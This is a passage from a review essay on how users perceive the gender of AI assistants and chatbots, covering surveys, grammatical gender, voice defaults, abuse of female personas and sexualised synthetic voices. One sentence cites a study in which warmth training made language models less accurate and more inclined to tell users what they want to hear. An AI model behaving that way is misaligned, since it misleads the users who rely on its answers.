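| Wong and Kim: male or female? | 250 | 75% | 25% | Not offered |
| Wong and Kim: male, neutral or female? | 101 | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Wong and Kim: give it a human name | 550 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Aumais: seven options, neutral in the middle | 588 | 40% | 18% | 42% |

Making people choose between male and female therefore inflated the share who see ChatGPT as male, probably by a lot, but it didn't create the lean toward male. More people said male than female in every row, even when they could easily have said "neutral".

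It's less clear why 93% of respondents were neutral in one survey and 42% in the other. Aumais asked which gender people "associate" with ChatGPT, which is easier to answer than which gender they perceive. Six of the seven options named a gender. Respondents also chose to take part, many through forums about ChatGPT, and people with an opinion on its gender are more likely to click on such a survey.

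Even respondents who gave ChatGPT a gender often held that view weakly. Of these, 41% were only "leaning" towards it, and 28%, or about one in six of the whole sample, said "definitely". A voice could easily override the impression. Among respondents with a gendered opinion, everyone who had used ChatGPT with a male voice saw it as male, and 65% of those who had used a female voice saw it as female.

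Among people who assigned ChatGPT a gender, 61% of daily users chose male, compared with 70% to 87% of those who used it monthly or less. People may become less likely to see an assistant as male as they get used to it, but Aumais surveyed everyone only once, and daily users may have differed from the start.

### The same lean with newer models

These surveys are old by AI standards, and most participants in the 2023 studies judged ChatGPT from a video. For *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults chat with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 in October 2026. Each person had five three-minute conversations. Before each one, the researchers secretly instructed the model how masculine or feminine to be, and afterwards the participant rated it from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine).

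When the assistant was told to be "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, a small lean towards masculine on a scale where 3 was the midpoint and 2 meant "slightly masculine". Women rated these conversations as a little more masculine than men did, though the difference was only just significant. Individual ratings varied widely.

The result suggests that the lean towards male isn't limited to ChatGPT or to 2023. But it doesn't show how people see these models in ordinary use, because the participants knew their task was to judge gender, and a model told to avoid gender and chat informally may write differently from one that helps with a boiler. *He or She?*, a 2025 experiment cited by Fadaei and colleagues, also found a male default for gender-neutral chatbots, although it varied with the chatbot's occupation.

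Participants explained their ratings by pointing to the style and subject of the replies. Models with feminine instructions wrote longer replies with words such as "aww" and "sweetie", while those with masculine instructions wrote shorter, more direct ones. The subject could outweigh the style. One participant leaned towards masculine for a model with "very feminine" instructions, because it knew about mixed martial arts and so reminded them of the men in their family.

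### Female, if it offers comfort

In their fifth study, Wong and Kim showed 300 people ChatGPT either summarising text or giving a user emotional support. Those who saw it summarise text again tended to rate it as male. Only 31% of those who saw it give emotional support put it on the male side of the scale. The two groups' ratings differed by 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate gap.

This fits social role theory, in which people infer gender from the work being done. It is also evidence against a simpler explanation Wong and Kim considered, in which people see any ambiguous humanlike thing as male, as they tend to with faces they imagine in clouds or electrical sockets. But the scale again had no midpoint, so the study shows only that the task can reverse which gender people lean toward. It doesn't show that most people who get comfort from ChatGPT think of it as a woman.

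If users infer an assistant's gender from the task, a gender-neutral assistant might always match the stereotype. Users might see Beacon as a man when it advises on a boiler and as a woman when it advises on a crying baby, whereas Emma may seem out of place in the first job and Paul in the second. Nobody has tested this with the same person doing both tasks, and people may stick with their first impression.

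Interviews give some support to the idea that users' impression of a chatbot's gender shifts. For *Beyond or within the binary?*, Lai and Tang (2026) interviewed 12 young people in China who used AI chatbots every day. The participants generally described a logical or lecturing tone as masculine and a patient, supportive one as feminine. One called the chatbot DeepSeek a "science/engineering guy" and its rival Kimi a "liberal arts girl". Many thought of a chatbot as a genderless or masculine tool when they were coding or writing papers, and as a woman when they wanted comfort.

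Some users chose the assistant's gender for a purpose. One woman wanted to understand a man she had a crush on, so she treated ChatGPT as male, reasoning that "a guy understands a guy better". She never told it to act like a man, but felt it answered like one.

Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is, especially since Lai and Tang recruited heavy users, partly through friends, and eight of the 12 worked or studied in the researchers' own field. All 12 had also used Doubao, a chatbot that isn't gender-neutral because it has a female cartoon avatar.

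A more basic problem is that the interviews may have created some of the impressions. One participant said she had not pictured the chatbot as anyone before the researchers asked, and another had not been aware of assigning it a gender until the interview. Lai and Tang infer that participants had already gendered the chatbot unconsciously. It could equally mean that people can come up with a gender for a chatbot when asked, as the Roomba owners came up with reasons for theirs. The second explanation fits better with the 93% who chose "neutral".

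### When grammar decides

In English, an assistant can say "I will do that" without indicating a gender, but in some languages it can't. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot to answer questions about menstrual health, and 13 college women in Lahore, Pakistan, used it for two weeks. It could write in Roman Urdu (Urdu in the Latin alphabet). Urdu verbs in the future tense agree with the speaker's gender, and the chatbot wrote "I will do" as "karungi", the form a woman uses, rather than "karunga", the form a man uses.

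The researchers had not given the chatbot a gender. Urdu's grammar required the language model to use masculine or feminine forms, but that doesn't explain why it used the feminine. The model may have associated the topic with women, or it may have copied the verb forms of the women writing to it. Lai and Tang's participants noticed ChatGPT copying their slang in a similar way.

One user had been reluctant to ask the chatbot personal questions because she didn't know whether it was male or female. She said she had no further difficulty once she had asked something and learned from the verb ending in the reply that it was female. Many Pakistani women follow norms of modesty that limit contact with unrelated men, and Shahnawaz and colleagues cite a figure of about 95% who prefer a female gynaecologist. Other users apparently gave the chatbot no gender. Five of the 13 called it a machine, a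 robot or an AI, and a sixth thought it typed too fast to be human.

Japanese offers more choices than Urdu because it has many words for "I". To test the effect of these pronouns, Fujii, Seaborn and Steeds (2024), in *Silver-Tongued and Sundry*, showed 201 people in Japan ten short, silent videos of ChatGPT. The conversations were nearly identical except that ChatGPT used a different first-person pronoun in each. Participants could describe ChatGPT as feminine, masculine, ambiguous or genderless.

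People mostly saw ChatGPT as masculine when it used the Japanese pronouns "boku" or "ore" and as feminine when it used "atashi". They also saw it as more feminine when it wrote "watashi", the standard polite pronoun, in the phonetic script rather than as a Chinese character. Some pronouns also suggested an age or a region. "Washi" brought to mind an older man, and "uchi" a young woman from the countryside.

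When ChatGPT called itself by the usual "watashi", written in kanji, most people saw it as ambiguous or genderless, some as feminine, and few as masculine. Fujii and colleagues had expected more people to see it as masculine, and they suggest that its politeness may have come across as feminine. If so, the tendency to answer "male" in the English-language surveys may not hold everywhere.

The comparison has limitations, though. Participants saw "watashi" alongside much more masculine pronouns, which could have made it seem less masculine. About 60% were women, and two-thirds had never used a chatbot. The researchers also made ChatGPT use the pronoun in every reply. Japanese speakers often leave it out, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary conversation.

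A persona used in many countries can therefore have different genders in different languages. Beacon could be neutral in English, a woman in Urdu and a man in Portuguese, and its verbs and adjectives would then contradict its notice that it has no gender. One respondent to Aumais said that ChatGPT always refers to itself as male in Brazilian Portuguese. A company that tested its persona only in English would miss these differences.

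Designers could tell the model to avoid gendered forms, but that may produce stilted sentences, and models don't follow such instructions perfectly. A rule against gendered verbs would also have removed the cue that put one user in Lahore at ease. Designers could instead pick one gender for each language, which would at least be deliberate, or let users pick, as Lai and Tang's participants mostly wanted.

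### "He", a man, and a man's abilities

A user who calls an assistant "he" doesn't necessarily picture a man, or expect it to be good at things men are supposedly good at. The Portuguese word for "table" is feminine, so speakers call a table "she" without imagining a woman. English speakers choose pronouns more freely, so their choice reveals a bit more about how they see the assistant, but they may still say "he" out of habit.

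Researchers have counted the pronouns people use for voice assistants in online reviews and forum posts. According to *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021), up to 76.5% of users called Alexa "her", and more than 81% called Siri "her". Nobody seems to have published a similar count for text chatbots. It would be a useful check on the surveys, because people writing reviews choose a pronoun without a researcher asking them about gender.

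| Study | Gender label or pronoun | Person pictured | Stereotyped abilities expected | Trust or deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kim | Yes | Only a name | No | No |
| Aumais | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fadaei and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Alexa, Google, Siri* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fujii and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lai and Tang | Yes | Yes | In some interviews | Trust, in interviews |
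| Shahnawaz and colleagues | In interviews | No | No | Comfort in asking questions |

Most of the evidence is about which gender users assign to an assistant. Wong and Kim attribute users' tendency to see ChatGPT as male to the stereotype that men are competent. They varied what ChatGPT did and measured which gender people gave it, which shows that abilities affect perceived gender. But designers need to know about the reverse effect, such as whether someone who sees Beacon as a man then expects it to know more about boilers, and the surveys didn't measure this.

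The few links between a chatbot's perceived gender and trust come from interviews. Most of Lai and Tang's participants said they felt safer discussing emotional topics with a female-seeming chatbot and trusted it more. But users may see a chatbot as female because they already find women easier to trust. One woman said she saw all chatbots as female because she found it easier to open up to girls, which sounds more like choosing a gender to suit the conversation than reacting to one.

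The woman in Lahore is better evidence that perceived gender can change behaviour, because by her account she hesitated to ask questions until she noticed the chatbot's gender. Her willingness to disclose changed then, but she came to trust the answers later, after checking one on Google. Her account is also one person's memory of asking about a very private subject, where a chatbot that seems female may matter far more than it does for a leaking boiler. Researchers could test the effect properly by randomly assigning Urdu speakers a chatbot that says "karungi" or "karunga", then counting the questions they ask and the advice they follow.

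Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) studied trust in ChatGPT among people of different genders in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, but did not focus on what gender they saw in it. They interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Men reported higher trust, especially in ChatGPT's performance, but the groups were too small to establish a difference. Non-binary and transgender participants found some of its writing about people like them condescending and stereotyped. The researchers also had ChatGPT write 40 stories about a non-binary character, in which being misgendered came up 13 times as a challenge. For the non-binary and transgender participants, how an assistant treats their gender may matter more than whether it seems to have a gender itself.

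The gender of the people behind an assistant can matter too. One of the women in Lahore called the chatbot a machine but still asked who might read her messages, and said she would change her questions depending on that person's gender.

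## Deployed assistants: default voices, user behaviour and effects on views of women

Most of the experiments so far were short, and the researchers set up the assistants themselves. Commercial assistants provide a different kind of evidence, because people use them for years and for their own purposes. They could also harm people who don't use them. If assistants that sound like women obey every command, users may come to expect the same of women.

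### From "female in character" to no gender

A 2019 report by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, brought this worry to a wide audience. *Enactive artificial intelligence* recounts that the report's title, *I'd Blush If I Could*, was Siri's reply at the time to a user who called it a slut. UNESCO criticised such replies, and criticised companies for giving assistants female names and voices by default.

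Companies were then quite open about the gender they intended. Alexa described itself as "female in character", and an engineer described Google Assistant as "a young woman from Colorado" (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*).

Blakemore's *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (2024) quotes a Microsoft spokeswoman who said in 2017 that a female voice was "the stronger choice" for a helpful and trustworthy assistant. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default*, female voices are also common partly because much of the speech data available to early developers came from women. The article also mentions a popular claim that people prefer female voices from infancy. Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, asked a scientist who studies babies about this claim, and the scientist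 knew of evidence for it only in roughly the first eight months of life. Most voice experiments also haven't found that adults trust female voices more overall.

By April 2021 the assistants' answers had changed. *Alexa, Google, Siri* reports that, when asked about their gender, Alexa and Google Assistant both said they didn't have one, and Siri called itself "gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish". Amazon stated in its branding guidelines that Alexa had a persona but no gender identity. Apple told developers not to call Siri "she" or "he", and Google advised them not to gender its assistant.

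Companies were slower to change the assistants' voices than their answers. Apple announced in March 2021 that users would choose Siri's voice, and Amazon gave Alexa a male-sounding option that summer, as Daily Nexus' *Virtual Reality* (2021) reported.

| Date | Voice settings |
|---|---|
| Until March 2021 | Siri had a female voice as standard in 17 of 21 languages, including US English |
| Spring 2021 | Alexa had only a female voice, and Google Assistant had a female default with a male option |
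| Summer 2021 | Alexa gained a male-sounding option |
| July 2024 | Apple gave Siri's voices generic labels and offered a gender-neutral one, though not as the default |
| 2024 or later | ChatGPT users could choose feminine, masculine or more neutral voices, with names such as Ember and Juniper |

The dates matter because a company can change a default voice or a scripted answer with a software update. Siri's joke about cacti is also a poor guide to how Gemini or Claude answer questions about themselves in late 2026. Language models generate their answers, so the same model may describe itself differently if a user rephrases the question or asks it to play a character. TechRadar reports that many assistants still default to a female voice but gives no count.

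### What users call them

Companies can ask developers not to call an assistant "she", but they have less influence over their customers. Abercrombie and colleagues collected about 39,000 English reviews and forum posts written between 2017 and 2021, and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant. The table leaves out the singular "they", which made up 3% to 5% of pronouns.

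| Assistant and source | "She" or "her" | "He" or "him" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, Google Play reviews | 77% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Alexa, Reddit | 75% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Siri, Reddit | 81% | 6% | 11% |
| Google Assistant, Google Play reviews | 37% | 6% | 55% |
| Google Assistant, Reddit | 11% | 4% | 80% |

The researchers describe these figures as shares of users, but their table gives pronoun counts, so someone who writes "she" ten times has ten times the weight of someone who writes it once.

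Researchers have concluded that people tend to see deployed assistants as female whatever their names and branding. Google Assistant doesn't fit this conclusion well. It had a female default voice, like Alexa, yet people mostly called it "it". The name seems a likely reason, because "Alexa" is a woman's name and "Google Assistant" sounds like a product.

This comparison of products is inconclusive, though, because the two assistants also differed in their marketing and in who used them. The software may have contributed too, if it used names as clues and linked "she" to Alexa more readily than to Google Assistant.

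The assistants' own words don't explain why people use different pronouns for them. Abercrombie and colleagues asked each assistant 100 personal questions, such as whether it had children. Two researchers judged 47% of Google Assistant's replies to be humanlike, compared with 22% of Alexa's and 12% of Siri's. Yet people were most likely to call Google Assistant "it". For all three assistants, the vocabulary of the replies was also about as close to words associated with women as to words associated with men.

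### Sexual and abusive messages

People are rude to many kinds of chatbot. *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* reports that in conversations with Jabberwacky, which won a 2005 contest for humanlike chatbots, about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex and 10% of the word stems were abusive. We can therefore learn little about gender from a count of abusive messages to a female assistant unless we have something to compare it with.

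Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, by the legal scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa, reports that the feminised chatbot of Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year. To interpret that number, we would need to know how many messages the chatbot received in total and how many of the same customers would have harassed a male one.

In *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, De Angeli (2012) reports that female-presenting chatbots attracted more sexual attention and more swear words than male-presenting ones, and that users applied negative stereotypes to them more often. According to *The Impact of Pedagogical Agents' Gender on Academic Learning* (Armando, Ochs and Régner, 2022), 200 people in that study chatted with cartoon characters, of which eight were female, eight male and three neutral. Users talked more about physical appearance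 with the female characters. Among the adult characters, they talked more about money and jobs with the male ones.

There were several characters of each gender, so a single provocative portrait is less likely to explain the result. Gender affected the style of the conversations more than their content. For example, a user might flirt with Emma or swear at her while asking the same question about the boiler that they would ask a male character.

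Vijeyarasa also cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female-looking agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male-looking agent and 2% for a robot without a gender. The gap between the female-looking and male-looking agents is the better evidence about gender, because the robot may have attracted less sexual talk because it looked less human.

Records from deployed products are harder to interpret than these comparisons. New Statesman (2021) describes a bot that a university team entered in an Amazon competition. The team saw severe gender-based abuse of its female persona. Some people started with abuse or switched to it suddenly during a normal conversation. Other abuse came from frustration when the bot didn't work well. Comparing this bot with a male one from another team would mix the effect of gender with differences in how often each bot failed.

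Users also choose their assistants, and sometimes create them. People who use Replika, a companion app, give their chatbot a name, an avatar and a gender. In *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, Depounti et al. studied a forum about Replikas, all female and in romantic roles. If those chatbots receive more sexual messages than an office assistant with a man's name, the main reason is probably what their users wanted them for.

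How an assistant should respond to abuse is a separate question from whether it should have a gender. *Let's Change the Subject* (2019) collected various systems' replies to sexual harassment and asked people how appropriate the replies were. Most systems trained on data did worse on this measure than commercial assistants or systems with hand-written rules. The study predates chatbots like ChatGPT, so this result may no longer hold.

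A persona that objects to abuse may not lose users' respect. *Enactive artificial intelligence* reports that Katie Winkle and colleagues tested a female robot that "fought back" against sexist remarks, and found that this could make the robot more credible. They replicated the result in the United States, Sweden and Japan. In the finance-coach experiment, by contrast, men preferred a female coach that left them in charge. Perhaps people accept assertiveness more readily in response to an insult than in advice about their money.

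### Whether obedient assistants change how people see women

Critics argue that female assistants harm women. Most assistants sound like women and carry out orders at any hour, and some have answered insults by flirting. In their view, users who experience this every day come to associate women with serving, and then expect real women to serve too. Blakemore quotes Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director of gender equality, as saying that assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices". According to a 2019 Vox article circulated by the newsletter The Hustle, people may even punish women who don't meet the expectation.

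The steps about the assistants described the market well in 2019, but they fit less well now that users have more voices to choose from and many see ChatGPT as neutral or male. The steps about users are a causal claim, and critics have argued for it more often than researchers have tested it. Seymour and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on the ethics of voice assistants. Six of the 14 theoretical papers discussed gender, and the reviewers list it among under-researched topics.

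There are reasons to doubt the claim. Women worked as secretaries and telephone operators long before Siri, so people who associate women with assisting may have learned to do so elsewhere. Users may also develop separate habits for machines, and someone who gives Alexa curt orders may still be polite to a receptionist. But if the "computers are social actors" account is right, people apply stereotypes to machines without thinking, and they might pick up stereotypes from machines in the same way.

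Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023), in *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, tested whether experience with a gendered assistant affects people's choice of human assistants. Participants played a game in which they tried to find a high-paying card. In each round, they could pay to search for the best card themselves, with a chance of failing, or delegate the search for free to an assistant that could find at best the second-best card. The assistant was named Jennifer, Charles or just "Virtual Assistant". A good assistant succeeded 80% of the time and a poor one 60%.

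In the experiment on carry-over effects, 637 people played ten rounds with one of these assistants. They then chose one of four human assistants, Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas or Richard, for ten more rounds. They knew that all four succeeded 80% of the time, so they had no practical reason to prefer one.

| Virtual assistant | Chose a woman after a poor assistant | Chose a woman after a good assistant |
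|---|---|---|
| Jennifer | 63% | 68% |
| Charles | 70% | 65% |
| No name | 63% | 60% |

More than 60% of participants in every group chose a woman, which fits the stereotype of assistants as female. But the virtual assistant's name made no statistically significant difference. The margin of error on each difference between names is about 13 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

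In the one exception, 73% of women who had played with a poor assistant called Charles chose a woman, compared with 44% of those whose poor assistant had no name. The difference among men was slight and in the opposite direction. I wouldn't rely on this result, because it was the only clear one among the twelve comparisons in the main analysis, and each group had only about 40 to 50 women. If it is real, a bad experience with a male assistant put women off male assistants, which is a judgement about competence rather than servility.

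A separate experiment by the same team seemed to find much larger effects. Participants played with both a good and a poor version of the same assistant, then took a timed word-sorting test of whether they associated women or men with pleasant words. Those who met the good version of Jennifer first were 46 percentage points more likely to associate women with pleasant words than those who met the poor version first. The effect was about as large for Charles, but in favour of men.

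These effects are too large to take at face value after a short card game. The unnamed assistant also shifted people towards women, by 42 points, nearly as much as Jennifer did. The reported standard error for Jennifer is 1.6 points, but a simple comparison of two groups of this size would give at least 6. Something other than the assistant's gender may have affected the test or its analysis.

That experiment also measured deference by having participants decide whether to let the assistant search for them. Overall, they delegated about as often to Jennifer as to Charles, and the rates differed by no more than 4 percentage points for either quality of assistant. When the assistant was poor, women delegated 11 points less to Jennifer and 13 points less to Charles than to the assistant without a name, though only the result for Charles was significant at the 5% level. This looks more like a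 dislike of human names for software than a preference for one gender. It also differs from the results of several robot and voice experiments, in which men reacted more than women did.

Voices might have a stronger effect than names. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* (2023) tested whether hearing a female, male or gender-ambiguous assistant activates gender stereotypes, in two online experiments with 140 and 397 people. The results were mixed, with some signs that the voice had small effects but no sign that the conversation topic had any.

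How a female character behaves may matter more than whether it is female. Armando and colleagues summarise an experiment by Jesse Fox and Jeremy Bailenson in which 83 people met a female character in virtual reality. She wore either masculine or feminine clothes, and either looked at them often or mostly avoided their gaze. Participants expressed more benevolent sexism, a patronising kind of goodwill towards women, when she avoided their gaze. This is some evidence that a submissive manner can affect attitudes to women. But the character had a body and a gaze, which assistants lack, and the researchers measured attitudes right after a single encounter.

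None of these experiments resembles years of giving orders to Alexa, so they can't rule out a slow effect. Researchers could test for one in a long trial with randomly assigned voices, but they would need to measure how participants treat women, such as how they word requests to female and male colleagues, as well as what they associate with women.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep gendered personas. Ashley Martin and Malia Mason found that giving technology a gender reinforced stereotypes but also made people more attached to it (reported in Staloch, 2022, *New psychology research finds people feel more attached to gendered technology*).

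### Letting users choose

If users pick the voice themselves, the company doesn't have to choose one gender for everyone, but users may pick according to the same stereotypes. Brennan and Cheong faced this problem with their AI for live events, which had a male voice. If they had added a female voice and changed nothing else, the two agents would have differed only in gender. Event organisers would then have been choosing between a man's and a woman's voice for the role, which Brennan and Cheong call a "referendum on gender".

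One proposal is to give any second agent its own personality, so that people can choose between different ways of behaving. This is also risky, because designers might make the female agent warmer and more deferential, which would build the stereotype into its behaviour.

That could also make its advice worse. Brennan and Cheong cite a 2026 study in which training language models to be warm made them less accurate and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and a 2024 study in which giving a model a gender changed its judgements. Emma and Paul would then no longer give identical advice about the boiler, and users might have good reason to trust one of them less. Brennan and Cheong suggest that designers check for this by changing only the gender cue in a model's instructions and comparing its answers to a standard set of prompts.

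Their case is a design discussion, and they didn't test what organisers would have chosen. The problem seems worst when there are exactly two voices. A menu with several female, male and ambiguous voices that differ in accent, pace and tone lets people choose for reasons other than gender. A company could also give the voices neutral names, as OpenAI does, although users would still hear most of them as male or female.

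### Sexualised voices for sale

Developers can also buy ready-made voices. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, has offered voices with labels such as "flirty" and "temptress", each in a female and a male version. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) tested whether listeners hear the two versions as equivalent.

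The researchers took the most popular female and male voice under each of three sexualised labels, along with four ordinary informative voices. The sexualised voices read either the company's flirtatious sample text or a neutral passage about rainbows. For each recording, 120 listeners in the United States and Canada chose the three most suitable adjectives from a list of 36, five of which were sexual, such as "seductive" and "sensual".

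| Text | Sexual adjectives for female voices | Sexual adjectives for male voices |
|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious | 57% | 46% |
| Neutral | 36% | 18% |

Someone picking adjectives at random would choose a sexual one about 14% of the time (5 out of 36). Listeners chose sexual adjectives only slightly more often than that for male voices reading the neutral text. They chose them twice as often for female voices as for male voices reading the same text. Across all the recordings, listeners also chose more submissive adjectives for female voices, and more dominant and positive ones for male voices.

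These results are better evidence of how the product portrays women and men than of prejudice in the listeners, because the female and male voices weren't equivalent. The instructions for generating all three female voices included the word "breathy", whereas those for the male voices used descriptions such as "smooth". The sexualised male voices averaged 70 hertz, far below the 111 hertz of the informative male voices, and a very deep voice may sound dominant whatever the words. The sexualised female voices were only slightly lower than the informative female ones.

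Listeners' reactions differed somewhat. The 25 men attracted only to women used more sexual adjectives and fewer negative ones than the other groups to describe the sexualised female voices reading flirtatious text. Other listeners were less impressed, and one said a voice sounded like "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy".

Ross and colleagues tested only three sexualised voices of each gender, so the figures may not apply to the rest of the company's catalogue. They also didn't ask whether listeners would trust the voices or take their advice. But their results suggest that changing the subject would do less to make the female voices sound businesslike than the male ones. When the voices read the neutral text, which was about rainbows, listeners' most common adjectives for two of the three male voices changed to "confident", "serious" and "intense", but for two of the three female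 voices they remained "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate".
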